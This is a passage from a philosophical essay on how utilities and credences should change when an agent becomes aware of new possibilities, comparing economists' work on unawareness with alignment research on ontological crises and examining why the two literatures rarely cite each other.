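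This gives part of a person's value system something to be accurate about. A patient who wanted the new treatment to degree 6.8 may turn out to have wanted it too much if it causes lasting damage that they would hate. But the standard is the patient's own intrinsic desires, and Williams accepts that no value is correct independently of the person. So we can use the argument to criticise the patient's desire for the treatment, but not a change in how much they mind the damage itself. Dietrich's rule covers both "cured", which is partly a means to other things, and outcomes such as freedom from pain, which the patient may want for their own sake.

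### What a sure loss would show

Betting arguments don't need a target. Suppose a patient pays £50 to swap a place on one treatment for a place on another, then thinks of a new possibility, reverses their preference and pays £50 to swap back. They are certainly £100 worse off than if they had done nothing. This shows that their earlier and later utilities don't fit a single plan, but it doesn't show which are mistaken, or that the patient should have kept the earlier ones. Once the first £50 is spent, swapping back is worthwhile by the patient's current values. Pettigrew says something similar about someone whose credence in rain goes from 0.4 to 0.6 without new evidence. They would certainly have been more accurate with 0.5 all along, but by the time they reconsider, they can no longer choose that.

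### A new option changes how two old ones compare

Even if the accuracy and betting arguments don't establish the utility rule, we can still ask whether it gives the right answers. Mahtani's cases showed that becoming aware of a new possibility can lower our credence in one old possibility but not in another that we had considered equally likely. Utilities can change in a similar way.

In this invented example, a patient can get relief from tablets or from injections that a nurse comes to the house to give every morning. The patient knows all this and values a cure at 10, relief by either method at 6, and staying ill at 0. Then, for the first time, the patient thinks of an implant that would release the drug by itself. Picturing relief that involves nobody else makes them realise how much they would mind having a stranger in the house every day. They still value relief by tablets at 6, but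 now value relief by injections at 5.

This violates Dietrich's rule. An affine transformation keeps equal utilities equal, so if both outcomes survive, the patient must remain indifferent between them. Yet the change seems sensible, even though the patient has learned no new fact about the injections. If they had instead thought of a blue version of the tablets, it would be odd for them to stop being indifferent between tablets and injections. The old utilities are the same in both cases, and the new outcome lies outside all the old ones, so a rule that uses only these facts can't give the right answer for both the implant and the blue tablets.

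A defender of the rule could reply that it doesn't apply to "relieved by injections", because that outcome was refined rather than preserved. By Savage's standard, the patient's old description was incomplete, since it left out the loss of privacy.

But refinement splits an outcome into parts, and this outcome has not split. Every patient who has the injections gets the nurse, so "relieved by injections" covers the same cases as before, which makes it a preserved outcome by Dietrich's own definition. A low value for a cure with damage had to be balanced by a higher value for a cure without it, but no kind of relief by injections is now worth more than 6 to balance the fall to 5.

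The defender could drop Dietrich's definition and say that an outcome survives only if the agent still conceives of it in the same way, and that the patient now conceives of the injections as an intrusion. But if the only evidence for this is that the utility of the injections has changed relative to the other outcomes, no change in utilities could violate the rule. Even the student who valued each band of exam marks by its rank could claim to conceive of the top band differently after a lower band had split.

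So the rule has content only if we can tell whether an outcome has survived without looking at its utility. Dietrich's definition meets this condition, but the rule then forbids the patient's change. We could instead ask whether the agent has a reason for the change that does not depend on the new possibility being there. The patient has such a reason, because they would still mind the nurse's visits if the manufacturer withdrew the implant. The student has none, since the top band is worth more only because there are now more bands below it. On this test, the utility rule becomes a default that the student breaks and the patient doesn't, like Bradley's principle that an agent shouldn't revise an attitude without cause.

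This default is weaker than Dietrich's theorem, because his version of the sure-thing principle rules out both changes. It is also harder to check, because someone who saw only the patient's choices could not tell the reasons for them.

### Choosing an experience that you cannot yet imagine

The patient did not foresee that thinking of an implant would change their mind about the injections, but people sometimes do foresee such changes. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices lead to *transformative experiences*, which greatly change how someone understands and evaluates the world. Her examples include becoming a parent and gaining sight after being blind. If your decision depends on what having a child feels like, and you can learn that only by having one, you can't assign a utility to parenthood in advance. Paul concludes that the principles of rational choice give no guidance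 on such decisions.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept most of the description but not the conclusion. In an ordinary decision, we know the possible outcomes but not which one will happen. A prospective parent doesn't know all the possible outcomes. New parents may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function reasonably well (an expansion), or that how much they enjoy their child's company depends on how sociable the child is (a refinement). Steele and Stefánsson therefore treat transformative experiences as awareness growth that the agent anticipates without knowing its content.

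In their model, the list of events ends with a catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent hasn't thought of. To value an outcome under the catch-all, the agent should ask how someone with the same preferences and beliefs, but more awareness, would value it. They call this principle Awareness Reflection. If *v* is the agent's present value function and *v*⁺ a value function that the agent might have after becoming more aware, then, for every outcome,

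*v*(outcome, given that I will have *v*⁺) = *v*⁺(outcome)

Usually the agent doesn't know which *v*⁺ it will have. It should now use the average of the possible future values, weighted by their probabilities, if it meets certain conditions. It must be sure that its awareness will grow and that nothing else about it will change for the worse. It must also expect its credences in the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same, and be indifferent about which value function it will have.

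Suppose someone values remaining childless at 5 whatever happens. They have a credence of 0.5 in an easy child, whom they would value at 10, 0.3 in a difficult one, at 2, and 0.2 in something they can't describe. If *u* is the value of the last, the expected utility of parenthood is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × *u* = 5.6 + 0.2 × *u*

They should have a child if *u* is above −3. Suppose they think they are equally likely to value the unforeseen part at 6 or at −10 once they know what it is. The average is −2, which makes parenthood worth 5.2, so they should have a child. If talking to parents like themselves persuades them that the probability of −10 is 0.6, the average falls to −3.6 and the value of parenthood falls to 4.88, so they should remain childless.

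Paul could object that these probabilities have no basis. Steele and Stefánsson point to the experience of similar people and the agent's own past decisions as a basis. For instance, someone may have found that career changes bring surprises, some moderately good and some moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson regard Karni and Vierø's utility for the unknown as a last resort, because it replaces the content of the surprise with the agent's feelings about being surprised.

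A betting argument does support a rule about values here. Suppose someone pays £400 for a ticket, though they are certain they will value it at £300 once they are more aware. They can expect to sell it later at a £100 loss. Unlike the patient who changed treatments twice, they could have avoided the loss by acting on a judgement they already expected to make. Steele and Stefánsson derive Awareness Reflection from a more general principle about preferences, which they defend by appealing to the need to avoid sure losses in a series of choices.

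In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give a similar argument for credences, although they think almost any actual change in credences is permissible when awareness grows. The argument constrains what a person thinks now about a change they expect, so it doesn't apply when awareness grows unexpectedly, as with the implant.

The argument needs one more assumption for values than for credences. Utilities at different dates have no common scale, so Steele and Stefánsson stipulate that present and future value functions have comparable units and levels. Suppose the future self who assigns −10 to the bad case uses units twice as large as today's. The bad case is then worth −20 on today's scale, the average falls from −2 to −7, and the person with even odds should remain childless. To fix the scale, the person would have to assume that at least two outcomes, perhaps ones unrelated to children,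 will be worth as much to them afterwards as now.

### Not knowing a value and coming to value differently

Someone who foresees valuing something differently may expect either to learn a fact or to undergo a fundamental change in preference. Bradley's wine drinker, who switched to red after hearing about heart attacks, had only learned a fact. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli hold that other preferences change fundamentally, without new information about something the person already wants. For example, a child who wanted to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer accountancy may not have learned anything that explains the change. Strohmaier and Messerli allow that all such cases may really be changes of information, but they think this unlikely.

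The patient who thought of the implant could be an example of either case. They may always have disliked having strangers in the house but never pictured the nurse's visits, so they didn't know what the injections were worth to them. Or thinking about the implant may have given them a new desire for privacy. Their choices would be the same either way.

Steele and Stefánsson's account covers agents who don't know the value of an unforeseen outcome. It treats that value as something a more aware version of the agent would recognise, and which the agent should estimate. The account assumes that the outcome will still be there for the later self to evaluate, so it doesn't help an agent whose goal has no successor in its new model.

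They briefly discuss fundamental changes, and say that the later self is either more enlightened, in which case the agent has good reason to defer to it, or an entirely different self, in which case the agent has no such reason. They recommend deferring only to the enlightened later selves, however improbable these may be. The agent therefore leaves a fundamental change out of the calculation unless she regards it as an insight, in which case she treats it as a case of not knowing.

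The agent still has to decide whether a change in values is a discovery of what matters or a change into someone else, and the answer can determine the choice. Suppose the prospective parent's possible future self who values the unforeseen part of parenthood at −10 has the person's current tastes, while the one who values it at 6 has come to love a domestic life that the person now finds dull and has lost interest in the work they now care about most. If the person regards this change as discovering what matters, both selves count, the average is −2, and they should have a child. If they regard it as becoming someone else, only the −10 counts, parenthood is worth 3.6, and they should not.

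A similar question arises for credences. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson exclude later selves who have taken mind-altering drugs or had strongly disruptive experiences. But if two later selves disagree about the weather, we can eventually observe which of them was closer to the truth. We have no comparable way to check whether the parent's later self has understood something or merely changed, unless there are facts about goodness for that self to be right about.

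## Does the difference in focus explain why the two literatures stayed apart?

Steele and Stefánsson ask when an agent should trust the values it will have after its awareness grows. Designers of AI systems that will outgrow their first model of the world face much the same question, so we might expect researchers who study unawareness and those who study ontological crises to read one another's work. Few seem to. One explanation is that economists have concentrated on beliefs and alignment researchers on values, so neither group found much it could use in the other's papers. This accounts fairly well for what researchers took from the other literature when they did use it, but less well for how rarely they used it.

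### What the reference lists contain

De Blanc's paper cites only Hutter's introduction to AIXI. LessWrong's wiki entry on ontological crises, last updated in September 2022, has a reading list of de Blanc's paper and three forum posts.

The other side of the sample consists of three papers by economists, all later than de Blanc's. Two are the paper containing Dietrich's theorem and Piermont's paper on unforeseen evidence. The third, *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022), works out the probability an agent should assign to the next thing it meets being new.

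| List | Entries | Entries from the other literature |
|---|---|---|
| de Blanc | 1 | 0 |
| LessWrong wiki entry | 4 | 0 |
| Dietrich | 23 | 0 |
| Piermont | 18 | 0 |
| Schipper | 75 | 0 |

The nearest thing to a link among the economists' 116 references is Schipper's citation of the philosopher Nick Bostrom on existential risk. The two alignment papers list only five references between them, so the sample shows much more about what economists cite than about what alignment researchers cite. De Blanc's single reference is also weak evidence of what he knew, because he builds his criterion from bisimulation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence without citing a source for either.

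### Unawareness in computer science

Computer scientists have studied unawareness at least since 1988, when Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a logic of awareness in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), published a year before de Blanc's paper, extended the Markov decision process, a standard model in robotics, to include unawareness. In a Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, moves to a new state with a certain probability and receives a reward. Four of the 2010 paper's 19 references are to work on awareness in game theory.

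Their decision maker knows only some of the available actions, but she has an extra one, called *explore*, that may reveal another. Whether she can learn to do nearly as well as someone who knew all the actions depends on how her chance of discovering an action changes as she keeps exploring. Suppose one action is still missing. If each attempt has a 0.1 chance of revealing it, the probability that she hasn't found it after 44 attempts is below 1 per cent. But if the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, she has an even chance of never finding it.

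This part of the model concerns beliefs about what remains to be discovered. The decision maker learns the rewards by receiving them. Halpern and colleagues add a separate reward for making a discovery, and mention the thrill a player gets from finding a useful move. This reward resembles the utility that Karni and Vierø later gave to the unknown, but it doesn't affect the rewards of anything the decision maker already knew about.

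*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) provides a closer link, citing Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism. One of its agents is a robot that fetches coffee. At first the robot can conceive of only one action, moving, and one fact, whether its owner has coffee. An expert who knows the whole problem steps in when the robot does badly, which makes it aware of other actions. An expert who tolerates more mistakes never mentions the umbrella that would keep the robot dry, because staying dry adds little to the reward.

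When the robot discovers a new factor, such as rain, it keeps the relative probabilities of its old hypotheses and moves a fixed share of credence to versions that include the new factor. Suppose it has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two hypotheses about what its actions depend on, and the share is 0.1, as in the experiments. The old hypotheses drop to 0.54 and 0.36, and the versions that include rain get 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio between the credences in the two old hypotheses is still 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

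The robot treats values differently, keeping its old estimates of how good each state is and assuming that the new factor makes no difference until experience shows otherwise. If it can't find any reward function that fits the rewards it has received, it asks the expert which missing factor matters. Innes and Lascarides assume that the true reward function never changes, so the robot only has to learn it. In their experiments, this robot learned faster than one that, after each discovery, discarded both its value estimates and its beliefs about the effects of its actions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the estimates or the beliefs were worth keeping.

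*Unintended Consequences* (2026) comes closer to borrowing from the value side. It models an agent who knows that a surprise may force her to abandon her current beliefs, and it cites Karni and Vierø's theory as a parallel. She assigns a numerical value to learning something unforeseeable and separately estimates how likely each action is to surprise her. In an online discussion of agents that don't update on evidence in the usual way, a commenter explained why conditionalisation fails when a new possibility appears and raised reverse Bayesianism, which is also a rule for credences, as an alternative.

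### What focus explains

De Blanc takes for granted that his robot has come to believe the corridor has five locations, and asks what should happen to its goal. Most of the economists take the goal for granted and ask what should happen to beliefs. Piermont, for example, proves one of his results for an agent whose utility function is the same before and after the discovery. If each group takes for granted what the other is trying to work out, neither has much reason to read the other's work.

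The exceptions fit this account, since most of the borrowing concerned credences or the chance of a discovery. Schipper is a better test, because he clearly knew something about a field close to alignment. He writes that people who study existential risk try to predict unprecedented events that could devastate civilisation, and he cites Bostrom's comparison of human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. The urn interests him because it raises a question about probability, which he answers with a rule from statistics:

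P(next object is new) = (α × number of new objects so far + θ) / (number of draws + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the start, and α reflects how much past novelties lead it to expect more. If θ is 1 and α is 0.5, then after nine draws that turned up four different objects, the agent should give a credence of (0.5 × 4 + 1)/10, or 0.3, to finding a fifth on the next draw. This partly supplies the number that reverse Bayesianism leaves open, but it does not indicate whether the new object would be beneficial or disastrous, which is half the problem for someone worried about existential risk.

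Schipper reads Dietrich in a similar way. In a footnote on reverse Bayesianism, he cites Dietrich for the rule that credences change in proportion, but not for the matching rule about utilities.

Dietrich's complaint about an "almost exclusive focus on state unawareness" is only indirect evidence that the difference in focus kept the two literatures apart. He offers it as one of two possible reasons why nobody had yet extended Savage's theorem to changing awareness. The other is a technical reason, that the theorem requires the agent to conceive of infinitely many states. He was also writing about economists, and his contrast is between states and outcomes, not beliefs and values. Karni and Vierø, for example, study the discovery of new outcomes but still revise only the credences in the old possibilities.

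### Results about values that alignment researchers could have used

If alignment researchers ignored economists only because economists wrote about beliefs, they should have taken an interest once economists wrote about values. Karni and Vierø's utility for the unknown appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2017, and Dietrich's rule for utilities appeared there in 2018. De Blanc wrote in 2011, before either was published, but the LessWrong entry could have included them and lists neither.

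Omitting Dietrich is easy to defend because his rule covers only the outcomes that survive, and after an ontological crisis there may be none. An alignment researcher who read the theorem carefully might correctly conclude that it doesn't address the problem.

A difference in focus can't fully explain why nobody in the sample mentions the utility for the unknown, since that idea is about values and would have helped with a known defect. De Blanc's translation can never give a new state a lower utility than the worst old one, because it averages the old utilities. Karni and Vierø's patient can rate the unknown below every known outcome. A programmer could borrow this idea by setting a low default utility in advance for any new state that resembles nothing in the old model. The agent would treat unfamiliar states with caution, at least until someone worked out what they were. The number would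 be crude, and the programmer would need a test for when a state counts as unfamiliar.

### Formalism, vocabulary and venue

The two groups use different mathematics, but this seems to have mattered little. Karni and Vierø's agent chooses once among acts, while de Blanc's moves through a sequence of states. Halpern and colleagues had already added unawareness to a model much like de Blanc's, with states, actions and transition probabilities. The main differences are that de Blanc's agent can't observe the states directly and gets no reward from its environment. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Institute of Labor Economics, points out that AI and economics share the framework of expected utility maximisation.

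Vocabulary is a more plausible obstacle. Someone searching for "ontological crisis" would not come across "reverse Bayesianism", and the keywords of Dietrich's paper include "outcome unawareness" and "small worlds" but not "ontology". But the text of his paper does use "ontology" for the concepts an observer ascribes to the agent, and unfamiliar terms did not stop Schipper from finding his rule in work on "exchangeable random partitions" by statisticians and population geneticists. People do search fields with unfamiliar terms when they expect to find an answer to their own question.

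The two literatures also appeared in different venues. De Blanc wrote for the Singularity Institute, and much of the later discussion took place on forums, while the economists published in journals such as the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Piermont and Schipper both cite papers from AI conferences, so there is no general barrier between economics and AI, but alignment may have been an exception. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the relevance of economists' rational-agent model to the design of value-aligned AI among the topics economists have neglected.

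Alignment researchers have borrowed from economics on other subjects. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent framework, which economists developed to study cases where one party acts on another's behalf. But that framework is much older and better known than the theory of unawareness. Publishing in different venues could therefore explain why alignment researchers overlooked a small, technical branch of economics but still used the parts that any textbook covers.

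### Where the utilities come from

An economist who infers utilities from choices can respond to a new ontology by observing the agent's new choices and inferring new utilities. The agent may have changed a great deal, but the economist never has to interpret a goal that has lost its meaning, because the utility function only summarises what the agent now prefers. Schipper follows this approach when he shows how to recover α and θ from an agent's bets.

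A designer can't infer the agent's new utilities from its choices. De Blanc imagines a programmer who looks at an ontology and assigns a utility to each state by hand, before the agent has chosen anything. If the agent then changes its ontology, there are no new preferences to observe until someone or something translates the old ones. So the ontological crisis arises for people who write utility functions and not for people who infer them.

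This explains the behaviour of most economists better than that of Dietrich, who doesn't rely on choices alone. He arrived at a rule for utilities, as we might expect, but he too didn't ask what happens when nothing the agent valued survives.

### Who matches the old possibilities to the new ones?

Dietrich could stop there because his framework includes a complete list of objective outcomes and states, which the analyst knows but the agent doesn't. Piermont likewise starts from a single objective state space, in which the agent at first perceives only the coarser events.

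De Blanc's corridor shows how much this assumes. An analyst using Dietrich's framework would list the real locations, say a, b, c, d and e, and specify which of them each of the robot's four old locations stood for. If the old third location covered both c and d, the robot has refined it. If it covered only d, the robot had overlooked c and has now added it. Either way, the analyst stipulates the match that de Blanc has to search for, because his robot has only two models with the same sensors and motors, and no list of real locations.

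Piermont sees part of the difficulty, worrying that the acts in such models are functions on a state space that the decision maker may not fully understand. In an appendix, he lets her bet on sentences instead and builds a common state space from them. This works because she still understands every sentence she understood before, along with some new ones, and each sentence has the same meaning at both dates. But a decision maker who has given up classical physics may no longer have a sentence about the movement of atoms to bet on.

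Innes and Lascarides similarly criticize models of unawareness in logic and game theory for taking an "omniscient view". They set out to model awareness from the agent's side, but their robot relies on an infallible expert who knows the true problem and can name the factor the robot has missed. The robot therefore never has to work out by itself how its old concepts fit the new ones.

The missing match causes trouble for beliefs as well as values, as it did for Mahtani's guest. The embedding that Roussos and Bradley ask the agent to choose works much like a translation map. So the more important division may be between authors who assume the match and authors who have to find it, and this doesn't coincide with the division between beliefs and values. If so, philosophers who work on embeddings have more reason than most economists to read the alignment literature, though the five reference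 lists don't show whether they do.

### What a missing citation can show

A missing citation is hard to interpret. The author may never have seen the work, may have read it and found it unhelpful, or may cite very little, as de Blanc does.

Even a complete count would not show which way the influence ran. Economists may have neglected alignment because they were interested in credences, or they may have stayed interested in credences because nobody they read was trying to write a utility function for a machine. Both could also result from the practice of inferring utilities from choices. An economist who does this has a reason to hold utilities fixed, and faces no ontological crisis that would send them to the alignment literature. In that case, neither the focus on beliefs nor the lack of contact would have caused the other.

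The most informative cases involve authors who knew one literature while working on a problem close to the other's. Innes and Lascarides also tested their method on a factory in which an agent joins two widgets. At first the agent can conceive only of whether the widgets are connected, so it takes connecting them to be the whole task. The reward also depends on whether the product's quality matches the customer's order. The agent discovers this because the rewards come from the environment and don't fit its first idea of the task. Innes and Lascarides therefore needed a rule for revising the agent's beliefs but not one for translating its goal. If they had instead written the goal in the agent's original terms, as "get the widgets connected", they would have had to decide whether badly glued widgets still counted.
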